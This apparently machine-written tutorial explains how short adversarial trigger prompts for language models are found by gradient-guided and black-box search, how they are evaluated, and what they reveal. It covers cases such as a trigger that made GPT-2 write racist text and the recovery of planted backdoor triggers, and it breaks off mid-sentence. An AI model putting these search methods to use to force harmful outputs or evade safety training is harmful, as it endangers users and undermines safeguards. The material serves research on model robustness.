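# Short Trigger Prompts for Language Models: How They Are Found, Tested and Interpreted

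## What a trigger prompt is

A trigger prompt, or trigger, is a short string of text that reliably makes a language model produce a chosen kind of output. A computer search usually finds triggers by swapping pieces of text and keeping the changes that move the output towards the target. The resulting string often looks like nonsense. Researchers study triggers partly because they expose weak points in models, and partly because it is puzzling that a model trained on ordinary human writing sometimes responds better to jumbled text than to a well-written sentence.

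In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues put the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of film reviews and gave them to a small neural network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The network labelled most of the positive reviews negative, including one that called its film "thoroughly delightful". The researchers had excluded opinion words such as "awful" from their search for triggers, because changing the label with such words would have been uninteresting.

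In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to the end of film reviews, followed by a blank, and had RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, fill in the blank. Nobody had trained RoBERTa to judge reviews, but its guesses correctly indicated whether a review was positive or negative about 91% of the time, more often than with the researchers' handwritten prompt, "this movie was."

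Both strings are universal triggers, meaning that one fixed string works when attached to any input from a dataset. The 2019 trigger pushes the model towards the same answer for every review. With the 2020 trigger, the answer still depends on the review, and the trigger brings out a judgement that the model could already make.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The OPT models, a family of open models from 2022, have a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. Triggers look odd partly because they are built from these tokens. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", placed after the name of a geographic feature, gets an OPT model to name the right continent more often than "belongs to the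 continent of" does. "sequelsStationrough" is three tokens with no space between them. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words, and their search returned strings such as "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles", which is also nonsense but made of recognisable words.

A language model converts each input token into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. The network uses the sequence of embeddings to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts these scores into a probability distribution over tokens. This distribution is the model's basic output, and a prompt is whatever text the distribution depends on.

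A left-to-right model, such as OPT or the GPT models, gives a probability distribution over the next token and writes by adding one token at a time. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. A masked model, such as RoBERTa, gives a distribution over a missing token and can use the text on both sides of the gap. The type of model makes little practical difference for triggers because, as Shin and colleagues point out, the same method works for left-to-right models as long as the token to predict comes last.

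Shin and colleagues converted the model's predictions for the blank into "positive" or "negative" by adding up the probabilities of a few label tokens for each answer. A second automatic procedure chose these tokens, and it did not always choose what a person would. For RoBERTa, the positive tokens included both "marvelous" and "philanthrop".

A search needs a single number to push down, and that number is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. If the target has probability 1, the loss is 0. At probability 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 (with natural logarithms). For a universal trigger $t$ the search averages the loss over many inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_N$:

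$$\text{loss}(t) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid t, x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the output the researcher wants for input $x_i$. For the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", $y_i$ was "negative" for every positive review in the batch. For the RoBERTa trigger, $y_i$ was the correct label of each review. The formula has no term that favors readable triggers.

### Access to gradients and access to outputs

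How someone can lower the loss depends on how much of the model they can see. Someone who has the model's weights, which is called white-box access, can compute gradients, which measure how steeply the loss would rise or fall if an embedding moved slightly in each direction. The gradients give an estimate of which token swaps are worth trying. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed that one forward and one backward run of the network are enough to estimate the effect of every possible single swap, whereas a searcher without gradients would have to run the model once per swap. Nearly all the triggers in the early papers depend on white-box access.

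With black-box access, which is what users of commercial models usually have, a searcher can only submit prompts and see the outputs. This is enough for some purposes. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched without gradients. They had one language model write candidate prompts, scored them by another model's answers, and asked for variations on the best ones.

### Instructions, soft prompts and planted triggers

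The instruction "Respond Spanish:" also makes a model behave in a chosen way on almost any input. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, use it to argue that a model is already full of things that act like triggers, and mechanically they may be right. An instruction differs from a trigger in how it came about and how people explain its effect. A person wrote it to mean something, and the model's response fits that meaning. A search finds a trigger by trying strings and measuring the results, so any meaning the string has is a by-product. The distinction is not sharp, since a search can find a string that contains part of an instruction.

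A soft prompt comes from a similar search that adjusts the input vectors freely instead of choosing tokens, so the result need not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. It cannot be typed into a chat window or used directly on a model with different embeddings. Translating it into the nearest real tokens does not make it readable, and *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the translation was gibberish. Authors call triggers made of real tokens hard prompts when they want to distinguish them from soft prompts.

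The word "trigger" is also used for backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a particular phrase will later set off a particular behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose if the phrase appears. A found trigger instead exploits a connection between phrase and behaviour that ordinary training created without anyone intending it.

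Searching for a string that produces a behaviour does not reliably recover a planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted triggers and tested whether someone who knew the behaviour, but not the phrase, could recover the phrase. Gradient-guided search failed because, as Hughes and colleagues explain in their companion post, it found other strings that produced the behaviour. A cruder method, which tried tokens from the vocabulary and ranked them by success, did recover the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked. Finding a trigger is therefore no evidence that anyone planted one, because many different strings can lead a model to the same output and a search stops at whichever it reaches.

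### What "reliable" means

A trigger's reliability, or success rate, is the share of inputs on which the target appears. For example, the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" was meant to make the classifier label positive reviews negative, and it cut accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Since there are only two labels, the share labeled negative rose from 13.8% to 70.9%, so the trigger's success rate was 70.9%. That figure alone overstates the trigger's effect, because the classifier labeled 13.8% of the reviews negative without it.

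Researchers also have to choose what counts as the target appearing. In their question-answering experiments, Wallace and colleagues counted a success only when the model's answer matched the target exactly. For a trigger meant to elicit correct answers, as in *AutoPrompt*, the success rate is the accuracy.

Some triggers are the whole prompt, so there are no inputs to average over. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token strings that make a model write a given continuation, and kept only those that reproduced it word for word. This selection is why every string they studied is perfectly reliable in that sense.

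### KL divergence and perplexity

Researchers are often interested in a whole pattern of output. They may want a string that makes a model behave just as it does after a natural prompt, meaning one in ordinary language. They usually measure the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For distributions $f$ and $g$, it is the average of $\log f(x) - \log g(x)$ over outputs $x$ drawn from $f$.

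Suppose that a natural prompt leads a model to answer "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. A trigger that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a KL divergence of

$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.09$$

from the natural prompt. A trigger that gives 0.1 and 0.9 has one of about 1.36. The measure is not symmetrical: with the first pair of distributions the other way round, the answer is 0.10 instead of 0.09.

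Real prompts lead to long answers with far too many possibilities to list. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, therefore sampled answers to the natural prompt and averaged the difference in log-probability over the sample. The differences add up over every token of an answer, so the totals are much larger than in the toy example. For "Name two ways to aerate soil." their search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, which they had asked to guess the prompt from the answers, proposed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", and that scored 19.4. The garbled string is functionally much the closer of the two. (GPT-4's guess also drops the request for exactly two ways, which can hardly have helped it.)

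Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If a three-token phrase has token probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens. If the probabilities are 1/10, 1/1,000 and 1/100,000, the perplexity is 1,000.

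On OPT-1.3b, Kervadec and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 400 for human-written prompts and about 30,000 for triggers. A model that gave all 50,265 tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,265, so OPT-1.3b predicts the average trigger not much better than chance. But perplexity varied widely among triggers, from around 2,000 to over 900,000.

In this report, loss refers to the target and perplexity to the prompt. Both use the same arithmetic, and papers do not always distinguish the terms. A good trigger can have both a very low loss and a very high perplexity.

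### Two senses of "hard to interpret"

One drawback Shin and colleagues listed is that their prompts "lack interpretability". This can mean that people cannot read the prompt, or that nobody can explain why the model responds to it as it does. The two problems usually occur together, which is why papers often switch between the two meanings, but either can occur alone.

The prompts of Batorski and colleagues are readable instructions about such things as tone, ritual or persona. A filter removed any that used the vocabulary of the task. On Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested, prompts of this kind averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for prompts that a rival method had tuned to each benchmark. Why a remark about style should help with a mathematics problem remains unexplained.

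One *AutoPrompt* trigger for getting a model to name an athlete's position reads "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". It isn't a coherent sentence, but most of its tokens come from sport, which partly explains why it works. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested more generally whether people can make sense of triggers. The four authors marked which tokens in their strings looked important, and their marks agreed fairly well with which tokens were hard to replace. Because they could see the model's output as they marked, the result shows that experts can make some sense of a trigger afterwards. It does not show that they could have predicted what the trigger would do.

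Finding a fluent trigger may not explain why triggers work, and researchers can look for an explanation without one. Kervadec and colleagues say they do not explain why ill-formed prompts can outperform human-written ones.

### A short history

This line of work began with *HotFlip*, which Ebrahimi and colleagues posted in December 2017 and published in 2018. It changed single characters to fool a classifier. Turning "mood" into "mooP" moved a news story about Soweto from the World section to Sci/Tech, but each change was tailored to one text. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues adapted the idea to find universal triggers, and in 2020 *AutoPrompt* used the search to measure a model's knowledge. For a while researchers hoped such strings would replace prompts written by hand, a goal that Rakotonirina and colleagues call somewhat obsolete now that models respond so well to plain requests. Researchers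 have also used the same kind of search to get round models' safety training. From 2023 a group of studies examined the strings themselves, beginning with Kervadec and colleagues on how models process them and Melamed and colleagues on "evil twins", their name for garbled prompts that have the same effect as natural ones. Other researchers call the strings "autoprompts" or "optimized prompts", and Nando Tezoh and colleagues called them "pseudoprompts" in August 2026.

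## Searching for a trigger with the model's gradients

GPT-2, an open left-to-right model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are $50{,}257^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, possible five-token strings. A computer that tested a million strings a second would need about ten billion years to try all of them on one film review, and a universal trigger has to work on many reviews.

Improving a trigger one token at a time takes far less computation than testing every possible trigger, but it is still slow. A five-token trigger has five positions with 50,256 possible replacements each, so testing every single-token swap would take about 250,000 runs of the model per input to choose one swap. Gradient-guided search uses a quick estimate to rule out nearly all of these swaps and runs the model only on the few that look best.

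### Estimating the effect of a swap

Wallace and colleagues define the best universal trigger as the one with the lowest expected loss on the target over all inputs:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $t; x$ is the trigger joined to an input $x$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the kind of text the trigger should work on, and $\tilde{y}$ is the target output. In practice the search averages over a batch of inputs, as in the earlier formula for $\text{loss}(t)$.

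The method for estimating a swap's effect on the loss comes from *HotFlip*, in which Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ lowers entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the slope of the loss along every entry, so the estimated effect is the slope at $b$ minus the slope at $a$.

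Wallace and colleagues used the same estimate with embeddings. Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by the model's embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the two versions agree. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of a candidate, the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps the same slope from the current token to the candidate. The assumption is good for tiny moves, but swapping one token for another is rarely that small a change.

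Once the forward and backward runs have produced the gradient, scoring each candidate takes only one dot product. In the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, ranking the whole vocabulary for one position takes about 39 million multiplications. For all the models that Wallace and colleagues considered, this ranking took less computation than a single forward run. The term $e \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking, and Shin and colleagues leave it out.

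### The search loop

The search that Wallace and colleagues built on this estimate runs as follows.

1. Choose a length. Longer triggers work better, and shorter ones are harder to notice.
2. Fill every position with the same plain token, such as "the".
3. Attach the trigger to a batch of inputs, run the model forward and backward, and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
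4. At the leftmost position, rank the whole vocabulary by estimated change in the loss and keep the best $k$ tokens.
5. Put each of these $k$ candidates into the trigger, run the model, and keep the candidate with the lowest real loss.
6. Move one position to the right and repeat steps 4 and 5. After the last position, take a new batch and go back to step 3, until the loss stops falling.

The starting token hardly matters. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the token whose embedding is nearest the average of all embeddings, and got similar results. They then tried several random starts, which all ended at about the same loss, and concluded that many effective triggers exist.

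They used 20 candidates per position for film reviews, 40 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 for GPT-2. Testing more than one candidate greatly improved the results. They kept these numbers fairly small because they had few graphics processors, and suspected that testing more candidates would work better.

Step 5 keeps only one trigger, which is risky because the best token for a position depends on the tokens that end up beside it. Beam search lowers the risk by keeping several triggers. With a beam of five and 20 candidate tokens, each of the five current triggers produces 20 new versions, the model scores all 100, and the best five go on to the next position. Beam search made little or no difference when Wallace and colleagues attacked classifiers, but it helped a great deal with models that answer questions by marking a phrase in a passage. For those models,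 the researchers fixed a target phrase such as "january 2014" inside the trigger and searched only for the words around it. The loss had to cover both the start and the end of the phrase, which may have made the surrounding words depend more on one another.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had also used beam search, but they ranked sequences of changes by adding up the estimates, with a fresh gradient after each change. With a beam of 10 and five changes to a text of 200 characters, this takes about 50 forward runs and 50 backward runs. Testing every change exactly, with an alphabet of 70 characters, would take about 700,000 forward runs. Wallace and colleagues used more runs than Ebrahimi and colleagues so that they could choose which triggers to keep by the real loss rather than the estimate.

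### One step by hand

The numbers in this example are invented, and the embeddings have only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the target label is "negative" and the current token's embedding is $(0, 0)$. The loss is 1.20, so the model gives "negative" a probability of about 0.30. The gradient is $(0.6, -0.4)$. The vocabulary has three other tokens.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | Predicted loss | Real loss |
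|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (1, 0) | +0.6 | 1.80 | not tested |
| dull | (−0.5, 1) | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| zoning | (0, 2) | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The estimate for "dull" is $(-0.5)(0.6) + (1)(-0.4) = -0.7$. The estimate for "zoning" is $(0)(0.6) + (2)(-0.4) = -0.8$. The estimate for "film" is positive, so the search drops it. With $k = 2$, the search keeps the other two for a real test.

The test reverses their order. "Dull" lowers the loss to 0.70, a probability of about 0.50, while "zoning" lowers it only to 0.95, or about 0.39. Both losses are higher than estimated, and the error is larger for "zoning". This is expected, because "zoning" is nearly twice as far from the current token, so the slope can change more over that distance. A search with $k = 1$ would have chosen "zoning" without finding that "dull" was better.

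In the real experiment, "dull" would probably never have reached the test, because Wallace and colleagues blocked opinion words. Without "dull", the search picks "zoning" instead.

### What AutoPrompt changed

Shin and colleagues adapted this loop to make RoBERTa and BERT, another masked model, give the right answer for each input. For each task, they wrote a template that fixes where the input, the trigger and the blank go. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the blank and the trigger go between the two sentences. The search starts with a mask token, the symbol that marks a blank, in every trigger position.

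The next problem is which words in the blank should count as which answer. For facts this is easy, because the answer to a question about someone's birthplace is the name of a place. For a label like "entailment", no obvious word fits. Shin and colleagues chose the label words in two steps. They first trained a simple classifier to predict the correct label from $h$, the vector that the model computes at the blank:

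$$p(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot y + \beta_y)$$

where $y$ on the right is a learned vector for the label and $\beta_y$ a learned constant. The model itself scores each word for the blank by multiplying $h$ with that word's output embedding, so the output embedding points towards the blanks that the word fits. In the second step they therefore gave the classifier each word's output embedding in place of $h$, and kept the words with the highest score for each label.

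For BERT, *AutoPrompt* produced the sensible label words "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor" for "contradiction", but "Agency" and two word fragments for "entailment". On a test with equal numbers of each label, 74.9% of BERT's contradiction predictions were correct, compared with 54.4% of its entailment predictions. Shin and colleagues suggest that their method works better for ideas that ordinary words express easily. Using three label words instead of one raised accuracy on film reviews by about five points for BERT and ten for RoBERTa, whereas changing the number of trigger tokens had little effect. An *AutoPrompt* result therefore depends on the label words as well as the trigger.

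Each step takes one forward and one backward pass to pick $k$ candidates, then $k$ forward passes to test them. Shin and colleagues picked candidates with one batch of reviews and tested them on another, so that a token would not be chosen only because it worked on the reviews used to pick it. After every round they scored the current prompt on separate development data, and they returned the best prompt from the whole search instead of the last one. For film reviews they repeated the search with 10 or 100 candidates, with one, three or five label words, and with three to six trigger tokens. These searches took two days on eight graphics processors and produced short triggers such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

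### Sampling swaps over all positions

The left-to-right loop uses as much computation on a position that is already good as on one where a replacement would help more. An alternative, called greedy coordinate gradient, considers all positions together. It ranks the possible replacements at each position by their gradient estimates, draws a random batch of single swaps from the top of these rankings, tests each swap by running the model, and makes the best one.

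Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, tried this on the harmless task of recovering the prompt behind a computer-generated picture. They scored candidate prompts with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The settings they cite for the method use at least 512 candidates per step, regardless of the trigger's length. Each step can change whichever position looks most promising, but it makes only one swap for all 512 tests. Going left to right through a five-token trigger with 20 candidates per position takes 100 tests and can change all five tokens, so the sampling method does not clearly need less computation for short triggers.

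Williams and colleagues also included random search, which draws swaps from the whole vocabulary and needs no gradients. They cite Andriushchenko, who argued that random search can do adequately if it has enough time. Random search is a useful control because if a gradient method cannot beat it with the same number of runs, the method's gradient estimates are not contributing much.

### Moving between tokens

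Another approach is to adjust the prompt's embeddings without requiring them to match real tokens, then convert them back into tokens. The obvious way is to take a small step down the gradient, snap to the nearest real token, and repeat. Wallace and colleagues tried this and found that it needed more steps than their ranking method. A small step often ends nearest to the token it started from, so the prompt doesn't change. For example, if two tokens lie on a line at 0 and 1 and each gradient step moves 0.2 to the right, a prompt that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, snaps back to 0, and never reaches 1.

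The other obvious method, finding a good soft prompt first and converting it to the nearest tokens at the end, avoids getting stuck but badly damages the prompt. Gradients at points between tokens shaped the soft prompt, and those gradients may not predict how the nearby tokens behave.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed PEZ, a method that avoids both problems. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt throughout the search. At each step it finds the real tokens nearest to the copy, computes the gradient for those tokens, and uses it to update the copy. In the example above, the copy moves to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1, so the prompt changes. Small updates add up instead of being lost, and every gradient comes from a prompt that someone could type. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose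 weights can have only a few values, which are trained by keeping a continuous copy of the weights.

Each step of PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass and doesn't test candidates. Wen and colleagues reported that it took about five minutes to learn three tokens from a handful of news stories. With two examples for each of four topics, PEZ reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 58% for the bare template and 75% for a soft prompt. The five-point gap between PEZ and the soft prompt is roughly the accuracy lost by having to use real tokens.

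PEZ's advantage over other token searches is less clear. On film reviews it scored 88.1% on GPT-2 Large, against 87.6% for a baseline that Wen and colleagues label AutoPrompt, and on news topics it led by about two points. But that baseline is the snap-at-every-step method, without the candidate testing that Shin and colleagues relied on. Wen and colleagues left out the testing because of the computation it requires, so their comparison does not show that PEZ finds better prompts than the original *AutoPrompt*, only that it needs much less computation.

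### Prompt generation and glitch tokens

In early 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins, who were working at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, posted a similar method on the Alignment Forum, which they called prompt generation. They based it on a technique from image recognition, in which researchers start with random pixels and adjust them until a network assigns the highest possible confidence to a label such as "goldfish". The resulting image shows what the network has learned to associate with goldfish. Rumbelow and Watkins did the same with GPT-2's input embeddings, adding a penalty and explicit corrections to keep them close to real tokens. They ran the search many times for each target word and counted the tokens that recurred.

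The method depends on tokens with related meanings lying close together. To check this, they sorted the vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. They expected a typical member of the cluster but kept getting the same few odd tokens, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had unusually small embeddings. Many of the tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, so they were near the centre of almost every cluster.

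When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it often failed. Its replies included claims that it could not hear, spellings of unrelated words, and insults. One request to repeat " guiActiveUn" produced "You are a banana." ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins then ran the same kind of test on every token in the vocabulary and found 374 problem tokens. They judged 241 of these to be merely confusing, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133, which were truly strange, became known as glitch tokens.

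The likely explanation is that the vocabulary was built from different text than the models were trained on. The vocabulary came from scraped web pages, including Reddit usernames, game logs and back-end text from online shops. The training text was more carefully chosen and left most of that out. A token that hardly ever appears in training keeps a nearly arbitrary embedding, and the model doesn't learn to handle it. A commenter on the post counted 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The commenter also warned that the clustering might be peculiar to GPT-2, which uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them. Rumbelow and Watkins found that in the largest GPT-2 the strange tokens lay unusually far from the average, so closeness to the centre doesn't explain their behaviour.

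OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, and a later commenter described the phenomenon as mostly gone from newer models. It still matters for trigger searches because the estimate ranks every token in the vocabulary, including any that barely appeared in the training data. A trigger containing such a token may work by causing erratic behaviour, and may provide no evidence of what the model has learned about the task.

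### Learning to write triggers without gradients

All the methods so far except random search need the model's weights. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, used reinforcement learning, which needs only the model's outputs. They froze a small language model and added a few trainable layers that alter its choice of the next token. This network generates a prompt of two or five tokens. The researchers run the larger model with that prompt on some examples and compute a reward from its answers. They use the reward to adjust the trainable layers so that good prompts become more likely. After training, they keep the best prompt and discard the layers.

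The choice of reward turned out to be delicate. If it were simply the probability of the correct label, training could drift towards prompts that push every input to the same label. (Those are just the triggers that Wallace and colleagues were looking for, but they are useless for classifying anything.) Deng and colleagues instead used the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of its strongest rival:

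$$\text{Gap}(c) = P(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c')$$

A prompt that makes "positive" 90% likely on every review has a gap of +0.8 on the positive reviews and −0.8 on the negative ones, so its average gap on a balanced set is zero. Deng and colleagues also weighted the gap more heavily when the prediction was correct.

A prompt can also earn a high reward just because it was tried on easy inputs. For a task that involved rewriting sentences in a different style, Deng and colleagues therefore compared each prompt only with other prompts tried on the same sentence. They subtracted the average reward for that sentence and divided by the spread. Without this step, training easily collapsed.

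With 16 training examples per label, five-token prompts from *RLPrompt* averaged 75.8% over seven classification tasks on RoBERTa, against 68.6% for handwritten prompts and 56.7% for *AutoPrompt*. *AutoPrompt*'s low score reflects the small datasets more than its use of gradients. On film reviews it scored 75.0% in this comparison, but 91% when Shin and colleagues gave it the full training set. A gradient averaged over 32 reviews is noisy. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that *AutoPrompt* does better with plenty of data, and they did not test *RLPrompt* on any model as large as GPT-3.

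Someone who has the weights and plenty of examples therefore has good reason to start with the gradient ranking. PEZ is attractive when running the model takes a lot of compute, and *RLPrompt* is the better choice when there are few examples or no access to gradients.

### Newer optimisers

Recent work on harmless tasks has mostly moved from searching for single tokens to editing whole instructions. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) starts from a human-written prompt with sections such as the task, the output format and worked examples. The search builds short programs of edits that swap, delete, duplicate or paraphrase words, phrases or sentences. A formal grammar guarantees that every program will run. The search keeps the programs whose prompts score best, combines and alters them, and finally tries small variations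 on the best result. In that last stage, a statistical model that needs little compute predicts which variations are worth testing, as the gradient does in *HotFlip*.

Hazman and colleagues report that their method outperformed *RLPrompt* and two methods in which a language model rewrites the prompt, on three fairly small models and four specialised tasks. They also report that the other methods sometimes made the starting prompt much worse, whereas theirs did very little damage even when it failed to help. The comparison favours methods that can edit a long prompt, since the tasks needed detailed instructions and *RLPrompt* was designed to produce a few tokens. The method helps people who want reliable prompts, but it does not yield better short triggers.

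Old methods for token-level search with gradients are still in use. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies prompts for classifying images, uses PEZ as its gradient-based baseline, with settings close to those of 2023. This suggests that PEZ has no obvious successor for harmless uses, though one choice of baseline is weak evidence about a whole field.

### How the search goes wrong

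The linear estimate always produces a ranking, even a meaningless one, so its failures are easy to miss. The simplest check is to print the estimated change beside the real one for each candidate tested. If the two hardly agree, the search is close to guessing among its top $k$ tokens, and the natural remedy is a larger $k$. Using one gradient to change several tokens makes the estimates less reliable, since each assumes that the rest of the text stays the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues took this shortcut to save time when they trained a classifier on altered texts. Their full search, which recomputes the gradient after every change, still succeeded in 69% of its attacks on the trained classifier. They attributed this mainly to the full search being stronger than the shortcut.

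Any string that produces the target lowers the loss, so a search can also return a trigger that gives the answer away. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues blocked opinion words, and Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any answer that appeared in the training data from their triggers for facts. These lists can still miss words that hint at the answer. When Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that makes a model classify negative reviews as positive, they got "comedy comedy blutarsky", which contains no opinion words but is not neutral about films either.

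A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post encountered a cruder version of this problem. He let a search change a tenth of the tokens in a paragraph about COVID to make GPT-2 continue with " SolidGoldMagikarp". The search raised the probability of that continuation above 99% by inserting the target itself wherever it could. Once he penalised repeating the target, the search never succeeded.

An uneven mix of labels can lead to a similar shortcut. In one dataset that Shin and colleagues used, 56.7% of the examples were labeled "neutral", and they found that with such data their prompts often just made the most common label more likely. Overall accuracy can hide this, but measuring accuracy for each label will reveal it, as will a trial with equal numbers of each label.

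Held-out data makes overfitting easier to spot, because the loss keeps falling on the batches used in the search but stops falling, or rises, on new inputs. Shin and colleagues guarded against overfitting with their separate batches and development data. Wen and colleagues saw a related problem with images. Longer prompts always matched the target image better according to CLIP, but beyond about 16 tokens the images generated from them did not improve. The extra tokens raised the score by exploiting flaws in CLIP. Williams and colleagues found the same weakness in every token search they compared. The searches lowered the loss, but an ordinary image captioner, which does no search, often wrote prompts that produced images closer to the originals. A better optimiser will not fix this problem, because the loss does not reliably measure the quality of the generated images.

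A trigger may stop working when someone types it, because the model's tokeniser may divide the text into different tokens from those the search chose. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "rawdownload", "cloneembedreportprint" and the combined token "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". If a search puts the two shorter tokens side by side, the model will receive the typed string as the one long token, with an embedding that the search never evaluated. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger to text and tokenised it again after each replacement, though they rarely found that this made a difference for triggers of three to six tokens. Converting a trigger to text, tokenising it again and measuring the loss on the resulting tokens is still worth doing before reporting the trigger, since it takes almost no time.

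## Judging what a successful trigger proves

A trigger that works on new inputs shows that the string changes the model's output, but finding out why, and what that reveals about the model, takes further comparisons. Researchers drew nearly opposite conclusions from the first two sets of universal triggers. Wallace and colleagues concluded that models relied on shallow clues, because the 2019 triggers made them give wrong answers. *AutoPrompt*'s triggers led models to right answers, which Shin and colleagues took as evidence that the models knew more than earlier tests had shown.

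### Triggers that cause errors

Wallace and colleagues first attacked film-review classifiers. After targeting positive reviews with "zoning tapping fiennes", they targeted negative reviews with "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut the same network's accuracy on those reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. They also attacked a classifier built on ELMo, a model that computes a word's vector from its spelling and context. A single invented four-character word, "u^{b", lowered that classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. These results show that the classifiers are fragile, but Wallace and colleagues did not investigate why these particular strings worked.

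The researchers did look for reasons in the next task, which used the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers put a single word in front of every hypothesis and tested three models. Adding "nobody" cut each model's accuracy on the entailment pairs from about 89% to 91% to no more than 0.5%, and one model labelled 99.4% of those pairs as contradictions.

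Neutral pairs were nearly as vulnerable, with average accuracy drops of 64 to 81 points. Contradiction pairs were much less vulnerable, and the five best triggers against them lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model.

The researchers tested question answering on SQuAD, a dataset in which the model answers a question by marking a phrase in a paragraph. They put a trigger containing a false answer in front of each paragraph. For "where" questions the false answer was "new york", and the search surrounded it with words such as "where", "area" and "they". The attacked model marked exactly "new york" for 46.7% of the 478 "where" questions. A similar trigger containing "january 2014" succeeded on 44.0% of the 713 "when" questions.

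Part of this success comes from the target answer alone, since a place name is a plausible answer to any "where" question. On its own, "new york" succeeded 16.9% of the time and "january 2014" 28.6%. The words that the search added account for about 30 percentage points of the first trigger's success rate and 15 of the second's. These words also worked with a different answer. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger unchanged, the success rate rose slightly, to 49.2%.

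The last experiment made GPT-2 write racist text. The search looked for six tokens that raised the probability of thirty racist statements the researchers had written. They generated 100 samples from the trigger alone and judged that 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. One token in the trigger names a group of people, but that token by itself led to explicit racism in only 2% of 100 samples, so it doesn't explain the result on its own. However, the researchers report no results for random tokens or for a natural sentence on the same theme. The figures are also a little rough, because each sample was supposed to get one of four labels, but the four shares in the paper's appendix add up to 110%.

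### Word statistics as an explanation

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the SNLI triggers exploited accidental patterns in the training data. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses, and some words appear much more often with one label than with the others. For example, a worker asked to contradict a sentence about a man playing a guitar can easily write that nobody is playing. A model can then learn to predict contradiction from the word "nobody" without comparing the two sentences.

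Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $c$:

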